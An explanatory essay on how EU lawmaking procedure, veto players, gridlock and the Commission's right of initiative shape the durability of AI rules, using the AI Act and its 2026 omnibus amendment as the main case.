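# How legislative procedure and agenda control determine the durability of AI rules

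## AI laws and what it means for a rule to last

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, the world's first comprehensive law on AI, came into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, puts safety duties on the makers and users of sensitive systems, and sets separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. As a regulation, it binds people and companies in all 27 member states directly. The EU's two lawmaking bodies are the elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in which ministers from the national governments vote. Within two years they had amended the act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI omnibus.

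The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems before anyone had to comply with them, but left the duties for general-purpose models in force. High-risk systems serve a listed sensitive use, such as sorting job applications, or form part of certain regulated products. Their duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI inside products, and the omnibus moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. In the chapter on these models, the omnibus rewrote only one paragraph, on how the European Commission, the EU's executive, assesses voluntary codes of practice.

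Political scientists look to legislative procedure to help explain such differences. Procedure determines who must agree to a change, who may propose one, who controls the timetable, and what happens if nobody acts. Agenda control is their term for power over whether, when and in what form a question comes up for decision. Voting rules alone cannot explain the contrast in the omnibus, because both sets of duties were in the same Act and the same majorities could have changed either.

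### The structure of the AI Act

The Act has 113 articles in thirteen chapters, and most of its rules depend on how risky a use of AI is. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act prohibits practices at the highest level, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The 2024 text had eight such prohibitions.

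The next category is high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, or is such a product itself, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. A system is also high-risk if it serves a use that the Act lists in an annex, such as credit scoring, marking exams, hiring or remote biometric identification. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and run a quality management system. Below this level the Act mostly requires transparency. For instance, providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as such. The Act leaves minimal-risk systems unregulated.

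General-purpose models fall outside these risk tiers because the Act regulates them by what they can do rather than by how they are used. All their providers have some duties, and providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, have extra safety duties. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added it.

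The lawmakers also staggered when the rules would begin to apply. The original timetable, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces, had four steps. The last column shows where each group of rules stood on 27 July 2026, the day the omnibus took effect.

| Original date | Rules due to apply | Already applying on 27 July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including a duty to make staff literate in AI; prohibited practices | Yes |
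| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models; governance bodies; penalties, except fines on providers of general-purpose models | Yes |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including high-risk systems for listed uses, transparency, and fines on providers of general-purpose models | No |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems in regulated products | No |

The omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). That was six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. Lawmakers can also weaken rules that already apply. They softened the literacy duty after it had applied for almost eighteen months.

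### How the EU makes and changes a law

Changing the Act requires the same ordinary legislative procedure that produced it, except for non-essential parts that the Commission may alter by itself. Article 294 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) sets out the steps. The Commission submits a proposal, and at first reading Parliament adopts a position, usually with amendments, by a majority of the votes cast. If the Council approves that position, the proposal becomes law in Parliament's wording. If the Council disagrees, it adopts its own position and the file goes back to Parliament. The European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* notes that neither body has a time limit at first reading, so a proposal can stay there for years without anyone voting it down.

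First reading has no deadline, so inaction leaves the existing law in place. At second reading, Parliament has three months, plus one if it asks for an extension, to approve, reject or amend the Council's text. Rejecting or amending it takes a majority of all members, currently 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against doing so. If Parliament takes no decision in time, the Council's text becomes law.

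If Parliament amends the proposal, the Council has three months to accept all the amendments. It must be unanimous to accept any amendment on which the Commission has given a negative opinion. If the Council does not accept them all, a Conciliation Committee, with equal numbers from Parliament and the Council, has six weeks to write a joint text, which the two institutions then have six weeks to adopt. These periods can also be extended slightly. If either six-week deadline passes without agreement, the proposal fails. If the proposal was meant to amend an earlier law, that law stays as it was, including its dates.

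The Commission keeps some influence after it makes its proposal. Under Article 293, the Council can amend the proposal only by unanimity, except in conciliation and in some budgetary matters, while the Commission can alter it at any time until the Council has acted. A government that wants a change the Commission opposes therefore needs all 26 others, but if the Commission makes the change itself, the usual majority is enough.

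The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* sets out two conditions for that usual majority. At least 55% of member states must vote in favour, which means 15 of 27, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against. Thirteen states can therefore block a law by withholding their support, and so can four if they represent more than 35% of the population. Three or fewer states cannot block a law, whatever their combined population. When a proposal does not come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the first threshold rises to 72%, or 20 states.

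The same thresholds apply to new laws and amendments, whether a change tightens a rule or loosens it. A qualified majority was enough to adopt the Act in May 2024 and to amend it in June 2026.

Most files never reach the later stages. Del Monte reports in *Understanding trilogue* that Parliament and the Council settled 86% of their files at first reading between 2019 and 2024 and the other 14% at an early second reading, usually after informal talks with the Commission. The omnibus was also settled at first reading. According to the European Parliament's formal record, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Council promised in a letter of 13 May 2026 to approve Parliament's position. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and the Council approved it on 29 June.

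The original Act took about three years from the Commission's proposal to the final votes, while the omnibus took about seven months, from November 2025 to the end of June 2026. According to European Sources Online, the Council settled its approach to the original Act in December 2022, Parliament took its negotiating position in June 2023, negotiators reached a deal that December, and the final votes came in March and May 2024. Both laws went through under the same treaty article, which fixes the order of the steps but leaves their speed largely to the institutions.

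### What durability means

A rule's durability depends on how long it keeps its content, whether it takes effect when promised, and whether authorities apply it. Scholars have not settled on one definition. *Durable by Design?*, a 2020 book on EU climate policy, collects several in its opening chapter, *The Quest for Durability*. Jenkins and Patashnik measure how long a law persists in its original form without significant change. Thompson looks at the political strength that lets a policy resist erosion or termination. Rabe treats political resilience and flexibility of design as separate components. Scholars have set no minimum period, but they often ask whether a policy outlasts one electoral cycle. The timetable for high-risk systems failed that test, because the Parliament that rewrote it was two years into a five-year term.

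The definition used here includes dates and application because the Act applies in stages, so its text could stay unchanged for years while no company had to do anything. The definition leaves out outcomes, even though the book counts them as a dimension of durability, because they depend on much besides the law. A rule can also last without being effective at reducing harm. The same chapter cites durable agricultural and transport policies that locked in unsustainable production and obstructed climate policy.

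Rigidity means that a rule is hard to change, whether or not anyone tries. A law that a small majority could amend tomorrow may last for decades because nobody with the power to propose a change wants to. A rule can also be so hard to change that it no longer serves its purpose. Policy scholars call this drift, and their standard example is a welfare benefit that loses value because lawmakers never adjust it for inflation. A fixed threshold for the "most capable" AI models would drift in the same way as models improved.

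A rule is entrenched when special procedures protect it from change, typically by requiring a higher majority than an ordinary law needs. The EU's treaties are entrenched because every member state must ratify an amendment to them. The AI Act is not entrenched, since Parliament and the Council can rewrite any of its articles. Article 290 TFEU only stops the Commission from changing the essential elements of a law by itself.

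Rules may also last for reasons other than procedure. *The Quest for Durability* discusses the older idea that policies create their own supporters and opponents. Pensions create recipients who defend them, while regulation tends to concentrate costs on a few firms and spread the benefits thinly, which invites attack. This idea fits the AI Act awkwardly, because the duties on general-purpose models fall on far fewer companies than the high-risk duties do, yet they held up better. But where the costs fell may have mattered more than how concentrated they were, since the high-risk duties affect firms in every member state, and those firms can complain to their own governments.

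Estimates of how long policies survive are little help in judging how unusual it is to revise a law after two years, because they measure whether a policy is still in place, as the AI Act is, and not whether its dates have moved or its scope has shrunk. *How long do policy changes matter*, which summarises a statistical paper, puts the half-life of an adopted policy at about 50 years, with most of the risk in the first few decades. At a constant rate of loss, that implies a chance of just under 3% that a policy disappears within any given two years. The chance is somewhat higher for a new policy because the risk is concentrated early.

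### The ways a rule can be lost

Patashnik (2008), in *Reforms at Risk*, found that the political struggle over major reforms continued after their enactment. Luetjens, in *On the Durability of Policy Reforms*, lists repeal, amendment and underfunding among the things that can happen to a hard-won reform. For AI rules, it helps to divide these outcomes more finely, because different people have to act in each case. In the EU, the first four below need the full ordinary legislative procedure when they change the text of a law.

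- Repeal removes a rule. Lawmakers can repeal a whole act or a single line: the omnibus deleted two items from what providers must enter in an EU database when they judge that a system on the sensitive list is not in fact high-risk.
- Amendment keeps the rule and changes what it demands. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. They now have to support the development of that literacy, with no particular level to reach.
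- Postponement leaves the wording of a duty alone and moves its date, as happened to the high-risk rules.
- Exemption takes some people or products out of a rule that stands for everybody else. The omnibus took machinery out of the direct reach of most of the Act and handed the matter to the EU's machinery law.
- Rewriting through secondary measures needs no new legislation. Parliament and the Council have told the Commission to specify by August 2027, in delegated acts, which high-risk requirements it will limit where product law protects people equally well. A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, so it is the opponents of the change who must find a majority.
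- Non-enforcement changes no text. The authority does not exist, lacks staff, or prefers not to act.
- Displacement happens when a higher level of law overrides a lower one. In the United States a federal statute can do this to state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. An EU regulation overrides conflicting national law in much the same way.

### Three hard cases

The first hard case is a rule that lawmakers delay before it has applied. One can argue that nothing was lost when the EU postponed its high-risk rules. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU said they set new dates because technical standards and national authorities were late, and maintained that the level of protection would not fall. EPRS reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023, and that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first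 standard came out in October 2026. Holding companies to duties before anyone had written down the technical details would have been expensive and possibly pointless.

Even so, the delay will have effects beyond its sixteen months, because the Act exempts any high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin, unless its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool first sold in early 2027 would have had to comply from the start under the old timetable, but under the new one it is exempt, as are further units of the same model, for as long as the design does not change significantly. Only providers and users of systems meant for public authorities face a final compliance date, 2 August 2030. The high-risk duties have kept most of their content, but by the definition above they are not yet durable, because they have yet to apply.

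Durability is also hard to measure when lawmakers widen a ban. The omnibus added a ninth prohibition, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. If durability meant the absence of significant change, this addition would count against the Act's list of bans, which seems wrong. The better test is whether somebody who owed a duty under the old text still owes it under the new one. The eight older prohibitions lasted by this test, because the omnibus left their wording unchanged. The new ban is also a reason not to treat rigidity as a virtue. Lawmakers said they added it because "nudification" apps were spreading, and they could not have done so if the list had been closed to amendment.

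The last case is a rule that remains law but has nobody to enforce it. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but enforcement, including the Commission's power to fine providers, began only a year later. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same starting date, 2 August 2026, for enforcement of the prohibitions, which had applied since February 2025. A gap that lawmakers announce in advance does not make a rule less durable, because the rule still does what they promised, though the promise may have been weak. Member states also had to designate national authorities by August 2025. Where a government was late, the rules did become less durable, because people lost part of the protection on offer although no one had voted to remove it.

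Losses of this sort are hard to trace because an inspection that never took place leaves no record, whereas an amendment is published in the Official Journal. Under the omnibus, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, is to receive "adequate resources", but subject to the EU's budgetary procedure. A budget could therefore halve the office's staff without any amendment to the Act.

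## Veto players: how much agreement a change needs

The wording of the AI Act can change only if the Commission proposes the change and Parliament and the Council both agree to it. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto players" for people and bodies whose agreement is necessary. His theory makes precise an idea that Montesquieu and James Madison used in the eighteenth century to defend two-chamber parliaments, in which each chamber could stop the other. By the same reasoning, the EU's chain of approvals might protect its AI rules.

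### The win set

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before a policy can change. A collective actor, such as a chamber of parliament, agrees by majority vote. Constitutions create some veto players, such as the US president, House and Senate, and coalition politics creates others. A small party in a coalition government has no legal veto, but it can usually stop a bill by threatening to leave.

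Tsebelis measures how easily a policy can change by its win set, the set of policies that would defeat it. In his example, three legislators set a defence budget and a social security budget. Each has a favourite combination and prefers budgets closer to it. On a chart with one budget on each axis, a circle centred on a legislator's favourite point and passing through the existing policy contains everything that legislator would vote for over the existing policy. If two votes out of three are enough, the win set consists of every point inside at least two circles, and such points always exist unless the three favourites lie on a straight line. If all three must agree, the win set includes only points inside all three circles, and there may be none.

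Adding a veto player can never enlarge the win set, because every policy that satisfies the larger group also satisfies the smaller one. Moving a veto player further from the others along a straight line cannot enlarge it either. A divided chamber is easier to move than a united one, because it can assemble different majorities for different proposals. A single person accepts only policies closer to their favourite than the existing one, while a chamber may accept something slightly further from its centre. Tsebelis shows that if the existing policy lies at distance *d* from the chamber's centre, the chamber accepts nothing more than *d* + 2*r* from that centre, where *r* is the radius of the "yolk", the smallest circle that reaches every line dividing the members in half. The yolk tends to shrink as the number of members with distinct positions grows, so a large parliament behaves much like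 one person at its centre.

A small win set rules out large changes and makes small ones hardly worth negotiating. A large win set allows change, but someone still has to propose it.

The EU's win set grew with the Single European Act of 1987. For years the governments in the Council had decided by unanimity, so each of them was a veto player. The Act brought in qualified majority voting, which turned a dozen veto players into one collective veto player. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, credits this change with the hundreds of laws that completed the single market within five years. The voting rule was probably not the whole cause, since the governments gave up their vetoes partly because they already wanted the single market.

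### Veto players who add nothing

The number of veto players can overstate how hard a rule is to change. In 1995 Tsebelis treated two chambers with identical majorities as a single veto player and called this the absorption rule. By 2000 he had extended it to any player whose position lies among the others' positions. Suppose three veto players want an AI rule with strictness 30, 50 and 70 on a scale of 100. The player at 50 doesn't make the rule harder to change. Each player prefers whichever is closer to their own position, the existing rule or the proposed one, so the proposal's supporters are those on its side of the midpoint between the two. If the players at 30 and 70 are both on that side, so is the player at 50.

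France illustrates the rule. A right-wing majority governing under the Socialist president François Mitterrand tried to legislate by ordinance, which needs the president's signature. Mitterrand refused to sign, so the majority had to pass the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws. A president from the majority's side would have had the same legal power, but that power would not have affected the outcome.

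Formal thresholds can also understate how much agreement a change needs. At second reading in the European Parliament, an absent member counts against any amendment, so poor attendance raises the share of votes an amendment needs from those present. Tsebelis calculates that an amendment needs support from two-thirds of those voting when a quarter of members are absent, and from three-quarters when a third are absent.

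Refusing a party's support has a similar effect. In the French Fourth Republic, governments sometimes announced that they would not count Communist votes, which left them needing a larger share of everyone else's. The same would happen in the European Parliament if the centrist groups refused to pass laws with far-right votes. If they later accepted those votes, the win set would grow without any change to the EU treaties.

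### The gridlock interval

When a body needs more than a simple majority to act, a range of existing rules can be safe from change in either direction. Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval. The members at its two ends are called pivots because their votes decide whether a proposal reaches the required majority. Keith Krehbiel is best known for applying this model to the US Congress, where ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 of 100 votes.

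Suppose the seven members of a body want an AI rule with strictness 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five must agree to any change. If the existing rule is at 45, the five members from 50 to 90 all want it stricter and can raise it. If it is at 75, the five members from 30 to 70 can lower it. Between 50 and 70, no five members want to move the rule in the same direction, so this range is the gridlock interval. A rule at 60 stands because only three members want it looser and only three want it stricter, while one is content.

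Now suppose elections lower every member's position by 20. The members want 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the gridlock interval runs from 30 to 50. The rule at 60 is outside that interval, and the five members from 10 to 50 all want a looser rule.

How far the rule falls depends on how the five members bargain. The member at 50 prefers anything between 40 and 60 to the existing rule, and the other four would accept anything in that range too. If the member at 50 refuses to vote for anything looser than 50, the rule moves to 50, and no five members can then agree to move it again. If a member who wants a much looser rule can instead make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, the rule could fall almost to 40.

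The required majority determines how large a shift the rule can survive. The table applies the same shift of 20 and the same hard bargaining by the pivot to four voting rules.

| Votes needed out of 7 | Gridlock interval before the elections | Gridlock interval after the elections | What happens to the rule at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 only | 40 only | Falls to 40 |
| 5 | 50 to 70 | 30 to 50 | Falls to 50 |
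| 6 | 40 to 80 | 20 to 60 | Stands |
| 7 | 30 to 90 | 10 to 70 | Stands |

The outcome also depends on which members change position. If only the three members who already wanted the loosest rule moved, to 10, 20 and 30, the interval would widen to between 30 and 70 and the rule at 60 would stand. With a five-vote threshold, nobody can loosen the rule until the fifth most lenient member wants something below 60, so an election that only makes lenient members more lenient would leave the rule in place.

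The Council works in a similar way, with two conditions instead of one. Governments can be ordered from the one that wants the loosest AI rules to the one that wants the strictest, then counted until the group meets both conditions for a qualified majority. The last government added is the pivot for loosening a rule. Counting from the other end gives the pivot for tightening it. At first reading Parliament needs only a majority of the votes cast, so its pivot in both directions is the median voter. A rule can therefore be loosened only if it is stricter than both the Council's pivot for loosening and Parliament's median voter would like. If the median voter wants a looser rule than that Council pivot does, Parliament's veto gives the rule no extra protection against loosening.

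### The argument for durable AI rules

One could argue from these models that AI safety rules will last. Changing the AI Act takes the agreement of several veto players, who disagree about how strict the rules should be. On this argument, they will go on disagreeing, so at least one of them will block any attempt to weaken the Act.

Some evidence suggests that distance between veto players protects laws. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead studied major repeals by the US Congress from 1877 to 2012 using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, they found that repeal was less likely the further apart the House and the Senate were. *Measuring and explaining regulatory reform in the EU* (Justesen and Citi, 2014) also supports this. It examined 169 EU laws in eight sectors from 1984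 to 2012 and found that the amount of regulatory reform depended on the size of the EU's membership and on the number of winning coalitions in the Council, meaning the combinations of governments that could pass a law.

Disagreement among lawmakers when they write a law may instead make it less durable. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied why Congress amends some significant laws soon after passing them and leaves others alone, and found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws made by strong, unified ones. Divided government and disagreement between the two chambers at the time of enactment also affected the chance of later amendment. Maltzman and Shipan argue that a unified coalition can better entrench what it wants.

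The findings on repeal and amendment are consistent if the timing of the disagreement matters. Disagreement between the chambers today makes a law harder to undo, but disagreement when the law was written may leave a compromise that more people want to revisit. The EU writes nearly all its laws through broad compromises between governments and party groups. If the American pattern holds in Europe, the broad compromise behind the AI Act may have made it easier to reopen. But Maltzman and Shipan studied a two-party system, and no single party in the EU could have passed the Act alone, so there is no single-party version to compare it with.

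### When most players want a looser rule

The argument for durable rules assumes that at least one veto player will want to keep the rule as it is. That may be false on the day the rule is adopted, or become false later without anyone changing their general views on AI. A government could consistently have supported strict high-risk duties in 2024 and then, after the technical standards were delayed, supported postponing those duties in 2026.

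This helps explain why the omnibus treated the duties on high-risk systems so differently from those on general-purpose models. The win set depends on positions as well as voting rules, and the same governments can agree about one part of a law and disagree about another. On this reading, a sufficient majority preferred later dates for high-risk systems, but no such majority wanted looser duties for general-purpose models.

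This explanation can fit any result. If a provision changes, an analyst can say the win set contained an alternative. If it doesn't, the analyst can say the win set was empty or that nobody used it. Ganghof (2003) describes measuring what the players want as a central difficulty in research on veto players. Testing the theory on the omnibus would require establishing what each government and party group wanted before the negotiations began.

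Ganghof also questions how researchers identify veto players and whether they should treat them all as equivalent. Both problems arise with the AI Act. The Commission has no vote in either lawmaking body, but its objection can force the Council to act unanimously. The European standards bodies have no veto, but their delay changed the timetable more than many governments could have by voting. A count of formal vetoes would either include the Commission as a full veto player or omit it, and would leave out the standards bodies.

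A law can be repealed despite many veto players if they all want to change it. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* describes how Congress repealed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, a health insurance law for older Americans, one year after passing it. Entitlements, which give people a legal right to benefits, are among the hardest laws to repeal, but within a year none of the three constitutional veto players in the United States was willing to save this one.

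### When positions shift together

A rule can become exposed even when the veto players disagree as much as before, if their positions all shift in the same direction. In the seven-member example, the gap between the loosest and strictest members was still 60 points after the elections, and the gridlock interval was still 20 points wide, but the whole interval had moved away from the rule.

The European elections of June 2024 are an obvious candidate for such a shift. They came a few weeks after the Council had approved the AI Act, and they moved Parliament to the right. The Council doesn't change all at once, because each government answers to its own national elections. This should make a simultaneous shift less likely, but it does little to prevent one caused by a worry that most countries share, such as European companies falling behind American and Chinese competitors.

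Researchers call this kind of change legislative drift, meaning that the lawmakers who later decide on a law want something different from those who made it. It is distinct from policy drift, in which a rule goes out of date. *EU law revisions and legislative drift* (2014) follows the revision histories of 158 major EU acts between 1958 and 2003 and finds that major revisions were more likely when lawmakers' preferences had shifted.

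Justesen and Citi, however, found no systematic link between the ideological make-up of the EU's legislative bodies and the amount of regulatory reform. The results don't necessarily conflict. The study of drift tests whether decision-makers have changed position since a particular law was adopted, which is closer to the gridlock model. A left-right scale may also be a poor guide to a government's views on technical product rules.

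American studies also tie the survival of laws to changes in who holds power. Ragusa and Birkhead found that repeals became more likely as voters removed the enacting coalition from office and preferences shifted to the left or right. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* reports that party factors had the largest effects on repeals in Congress, and describes repeals as long contests between two great "teams". In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found that federal programmes were commonly restructured or terminated, contrary to the usual view that they never die. They argue that Congress is most likely to end, cut or remake a programme when the party balance in Congress differs substantially from when the programme was created.

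If changes of power drive repeal, the risk should build up over time, as Ragusa's earlier work found. According to the political science blog Good Authority, his 2010 study followed landmark US laws from 1951 to 2006 and counted a repeal whenever Congress removed at least one major provision. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), he reports that the risk rose for about five Congresses, or ten years, and then fell steadily. He concluded that the 2010 health care law would be most at risk about a decade later. The drive to repeal that law ended in a failed vote in 2017.

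The AI Act was only two years old when the omnibus changed it, which is early by this measure. But Ragusa counted repeals of major provisions, while the omnibus mainly moved dates and narrowed duties, so the American curve can't show whether the EU acted unusually fast. It does suggest that a two-year-old law has not yet passed the period when repeal is most likely.

The 2024 elections can explain only part of what happened to the AI Act. If a general move to the right had been the main cause, it would probably have weakened the duties on general-purpose models too. The omnibus also added a prohibition, so at least on that subject lawmakers wanted a stricter rule than they had adopted two years earlier.

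### Weak rules last too

Vetoes protect whatever rule is in force. Some economists had argued that having many veto players causes high budget deficits. Tsebelis (2002) argues in *Veto Players* that many veto players instead preserve whatever a country is used to, for example high deficits in Italy and low ones in Switzerland. He declines to call stability good or bad in general, because whether people want it depends on whether they like the existing policy.

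A high threshold for amending AI rules therefore helps only if the first version is good. Suppose lawmakers adopt a weak duty for the most capable models because they know little about the risks. Five of the seven members in the example would have to agree to strengthen it. If the original rule had been at 50, the four members from 60 to 90 would have wanted a stricter one but could not have passed it.

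The model also shows why a weakened rule may not recover. After the elections, the rule fell from 60 to 50. Suppose the next elections restore the members' original positions, so the gridlock interval again runs from 50 to 70. The rule is now at the lower edge of the interval, and fewer than five members want to raise it. It stays at 50, even though the same members with the same views had kept it at 60. A temporary political shift can therefore have a lasting effect, and a supermajority requirement makes that effect harder to reverse.

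The same asymmetry can also favour safety. If public alarm after an accident made every veto player want stricter rules for a few years, lawmakers could tighten the rule, and the stricter version might survive after the alarm had passed. The Act is too recent to show which effect is more common for AI rules.

Policy can change even when the legislature is deadlocked. Tsebelis argues that deadlock gives judges and officials more room to act, because lawmakers can't easily overrule them. The text of a rule might then stay the same for years while its practical meaning changes.

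### How often the EU has cut back its own laws

Until recently, many scholars doubted that the EU would weaken its own legislation. Cuts needed the agreement of many actors, and researchers usually assumed that the Commission and Parliament wanted more EU law. Gravey and Jordan (2016), in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, tested this on environmental policy between 1992 and 2014. They chose 19 directives and regulations that national governments or the Commission had publicly targeted for cutting or simplification and that the EU had reformed at least once. These laws had gone through a total of 47 reforms.

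Gravey and Jordan compared each version of a law with the one before it. They recorded whether the law as a whole had expanded, stayed the same or shrunk, and did the same for its individual instruments, such as a limit on one pollutant or a duty to publish information. For both, they looked at number, scope and strictness. For example, covering fewer factories counted as a loss of scope, and raising the permitted level of a pollutant as a loss of strictness.

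Sixteen of the 19 laws had something cut, but cutting was still less common than expansion or no change. Cuts were most frequent in the number of instruments, where they made up 12% of outcomes. They mostly affected details, with Gravey and Jordan finding 28 instances of cutting among the instruments and only five at the level of whole laws. In an extreme case, the 2006 Bathing Water Directive removed 26 instruments, including binding values for acidity and phenols, and added ten. By contrast, EU rules on waste shipments lost four instruments and gained 30 between 1984 and 2006.

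Political pressure seems to have made some difference. In the 18 reforms that did not follow an open call for cuts, the rate of cutting ranged from 2% to 6%, depending on what Gravey and Jordan measured. Cutting was the least frequent outcome even in the 29 reforms that followed such a call.

The study includes only laws that the EU reformed, so it can't show how often demands for cuts failed. It also counts every change equally, so a new exemption for a minor case matters as much as the loss of a central limit. Environmental rules may also have had better-organised defenders than AI rules do. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the EU's many veto players prevent it from weakening its laws.

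Gravey and Jordan suggest two reasons why cuts happen in a system that runs on consensus. The first comes from Paul Pierson's work on welfare states. Sharing power among many actors makes cuts harder to agree on, but also makes it harder for voters to know whom to blame for them. Environmental rules are especially exposed because their benefits are spread thinly over many people and many years, so few voters notice when a rule gets weaker. Much the same is true of AI safety duties, whose main benefit is that certain accidents don't happen.

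The second reason is that lawmakers who must overcome many vetoes often combine cuts with expansions in one reform, so that each side gets something. Gravey and Jordan found such mixtures throughout their sample. The omnibus also combined the two, loosening some duties and adding a prohibition.

Whoever writes the proposal has a good deal of influence over the resulting law. A win set usually contains many possible laws, and a veto player can only accept or refuse the one on offer. Tsebelis points out that the power to propose matters more when the win set is large, and not at all when no change is possible. In the EU, that power starts with the Commission. Citi (2016), in *Institutional constraints, legislative activism and policy change*, found that the Commission increases its legislative activity when the EU's institutions leave room for greater policy change.

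## The power to reopen a law: the European Commission's right of initiative

Only the Commission can propose an amendment to the AI Act, so most governments and most members of Parliament could want to change the law and still have nothing to vote on. The Commission can prevent a decision by making no proposal, which political scientists call gatekeeping. When it does make a proposal, it writes the first text, which gives it proposal power. How much these powers affect a rule's durability depends on what Parliament and the Council can do with a proposal.

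### The take-it-or-leave-it model

The standard model of proposal power grew out of research on American local budgets. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied places where officials propose a school budget and residents vote yes or no. They showed that officials can get a larger budget than the median voter wants, because voters can only choose between the proposal and whatever happens if they reject it. Economists had usually assumed that majority voting produces the median voter's preferred budget.

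Suppose the median voter wants to spend $4 million on schools and dislikes overspending and underspending equally, while the officials want as large a budget as possible. If a "no" vote leaves the schools with nothing, the voter will accept any budget up to $8 million. If a "no" vote leaves them with $3 million, the voter will accept no more than $5 million. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, since the officials can then no longer threaten to leave the schools with nothing. They admitted that this looked perverse. In Oregon, a formula set the fallback budget at the district's 1916 spending plus 6% for every year since, so the officials could not change it.

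The model works the same way for a proposer who wants less of something. Suppose an AI rule's strictness can run from 0 to 100. The deciding legislator, whose vote settles whether a proposal passes, wants 40, and the proposer wants 10. If the existing rule is at 50, the legislator will accept anything between 30 and 50, so the proposer offers 30 and it passes. If the existing rule is at 80, the legislator will accept anything from 0 to 80, so the proposer offers 10 and it passes.

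| Existing rule | What the legislator would accept | Result if the legislator can only say yes or no | Result if the legislator can rewrite the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 to 80 | 10 | 40 |
| 65 | 15 to 65 | 15 | 40 |
| 50 | 30 to 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 40 | Only 40 | 40, no proposal | 40, no proposal |
| 20 | 20 to 60 | 20, no proposal | 20, no proposal |

If the legislator can rewrite the text, the proposer loses its influence over the wording but can still act as a gatekeeper. With the rule at 20, the legislator would like to tighten it, but the proposer makes no proposal because any proposal would end in a stricter rule than the proposer wants.

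A proposer has the most room to change a rule when it is far from what the deciding legislator wants, and that distance can grow without any amendment. The wording of the AI Act's high-risk duties had not changed, but they became more expensive to meet once the technical standards were late. In the model, this moved the rule away from what the governments that adopted it wanted, so they would now accept a larger loosening than they would have in 2024.

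Romer and Rosenthal modeled a single vote on a single question, with a proposer who knows exactly what the voters want. But EU negotiators trade concessions across many questions, and the Commission has to guess what will pass.

### How much of the text the Commission controls

The EU comes closest to the model at the start of the procedure, where Parliament and the Council can only ask the Commission for a proposal. Article 225 of the treaty, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union in 2016, lets Parliament request one by a majority of all its members. Article 241 lets the Council do so by a simple majority, which is 14 of 27 governments. If the Commission declines, it only has to explain why. Parliament has complained that the Commission failed to follow up most of the requests Parliament adopted between 2011 and 2019 with an appropriate proposal.

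Parliament and the Council can amend the Commission's proposals, unlike the voters in the model. But under Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council needs unanimity to change the text against the Commission's will, so the EU falls between the last two columns of the table.

Suppose seven governments want an AI rule with a strictness of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, the existing rule is at 80, and five governments must agree to pass a new law. The Commission wants 10. It needs the vote of the fifth most lenient government, at 50, which will accept anything down to 20, so it proposes 20. The five governments from 30 to 70 would all prefer 35. But changing the Commission's text takes all seven votes, so either of the governments at 10 and 20 can block the change, and the proposal at 20 passes.

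The governments at 30, 40 and 50 could still get 35 through conciliation, a longer route where the unanimity rule does not apply and a qualified majority of governments can settle a joint text with Parliament. The governments at 10 and 20 would provide the other two votes, because if conciliation fails the rule stays at 80, which they like even less than 35. To reach conciliation, the three governments need time and a majority in Parliament that agrees with them. The unanimity rule therefore protects the Commission most when the other institutions are in a hurry.

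### When the Commission may withdraw a proposal

The Commission can also withdraw a proposal. The leading case concerns a general law on emergency loans and grants to countries outside the EU, which the Commission proposed in July 2011. Until then, Parliament and the Council had legislated separately for each country, and the Commission wanted the power to approve each loan or grant itself. By April 2013, Parliament and the Council had agreed in principle to keep those decisions for themselves. The Commission withdrew the proposal on 8 May 2013, and the Council sued, supported by ten governments.

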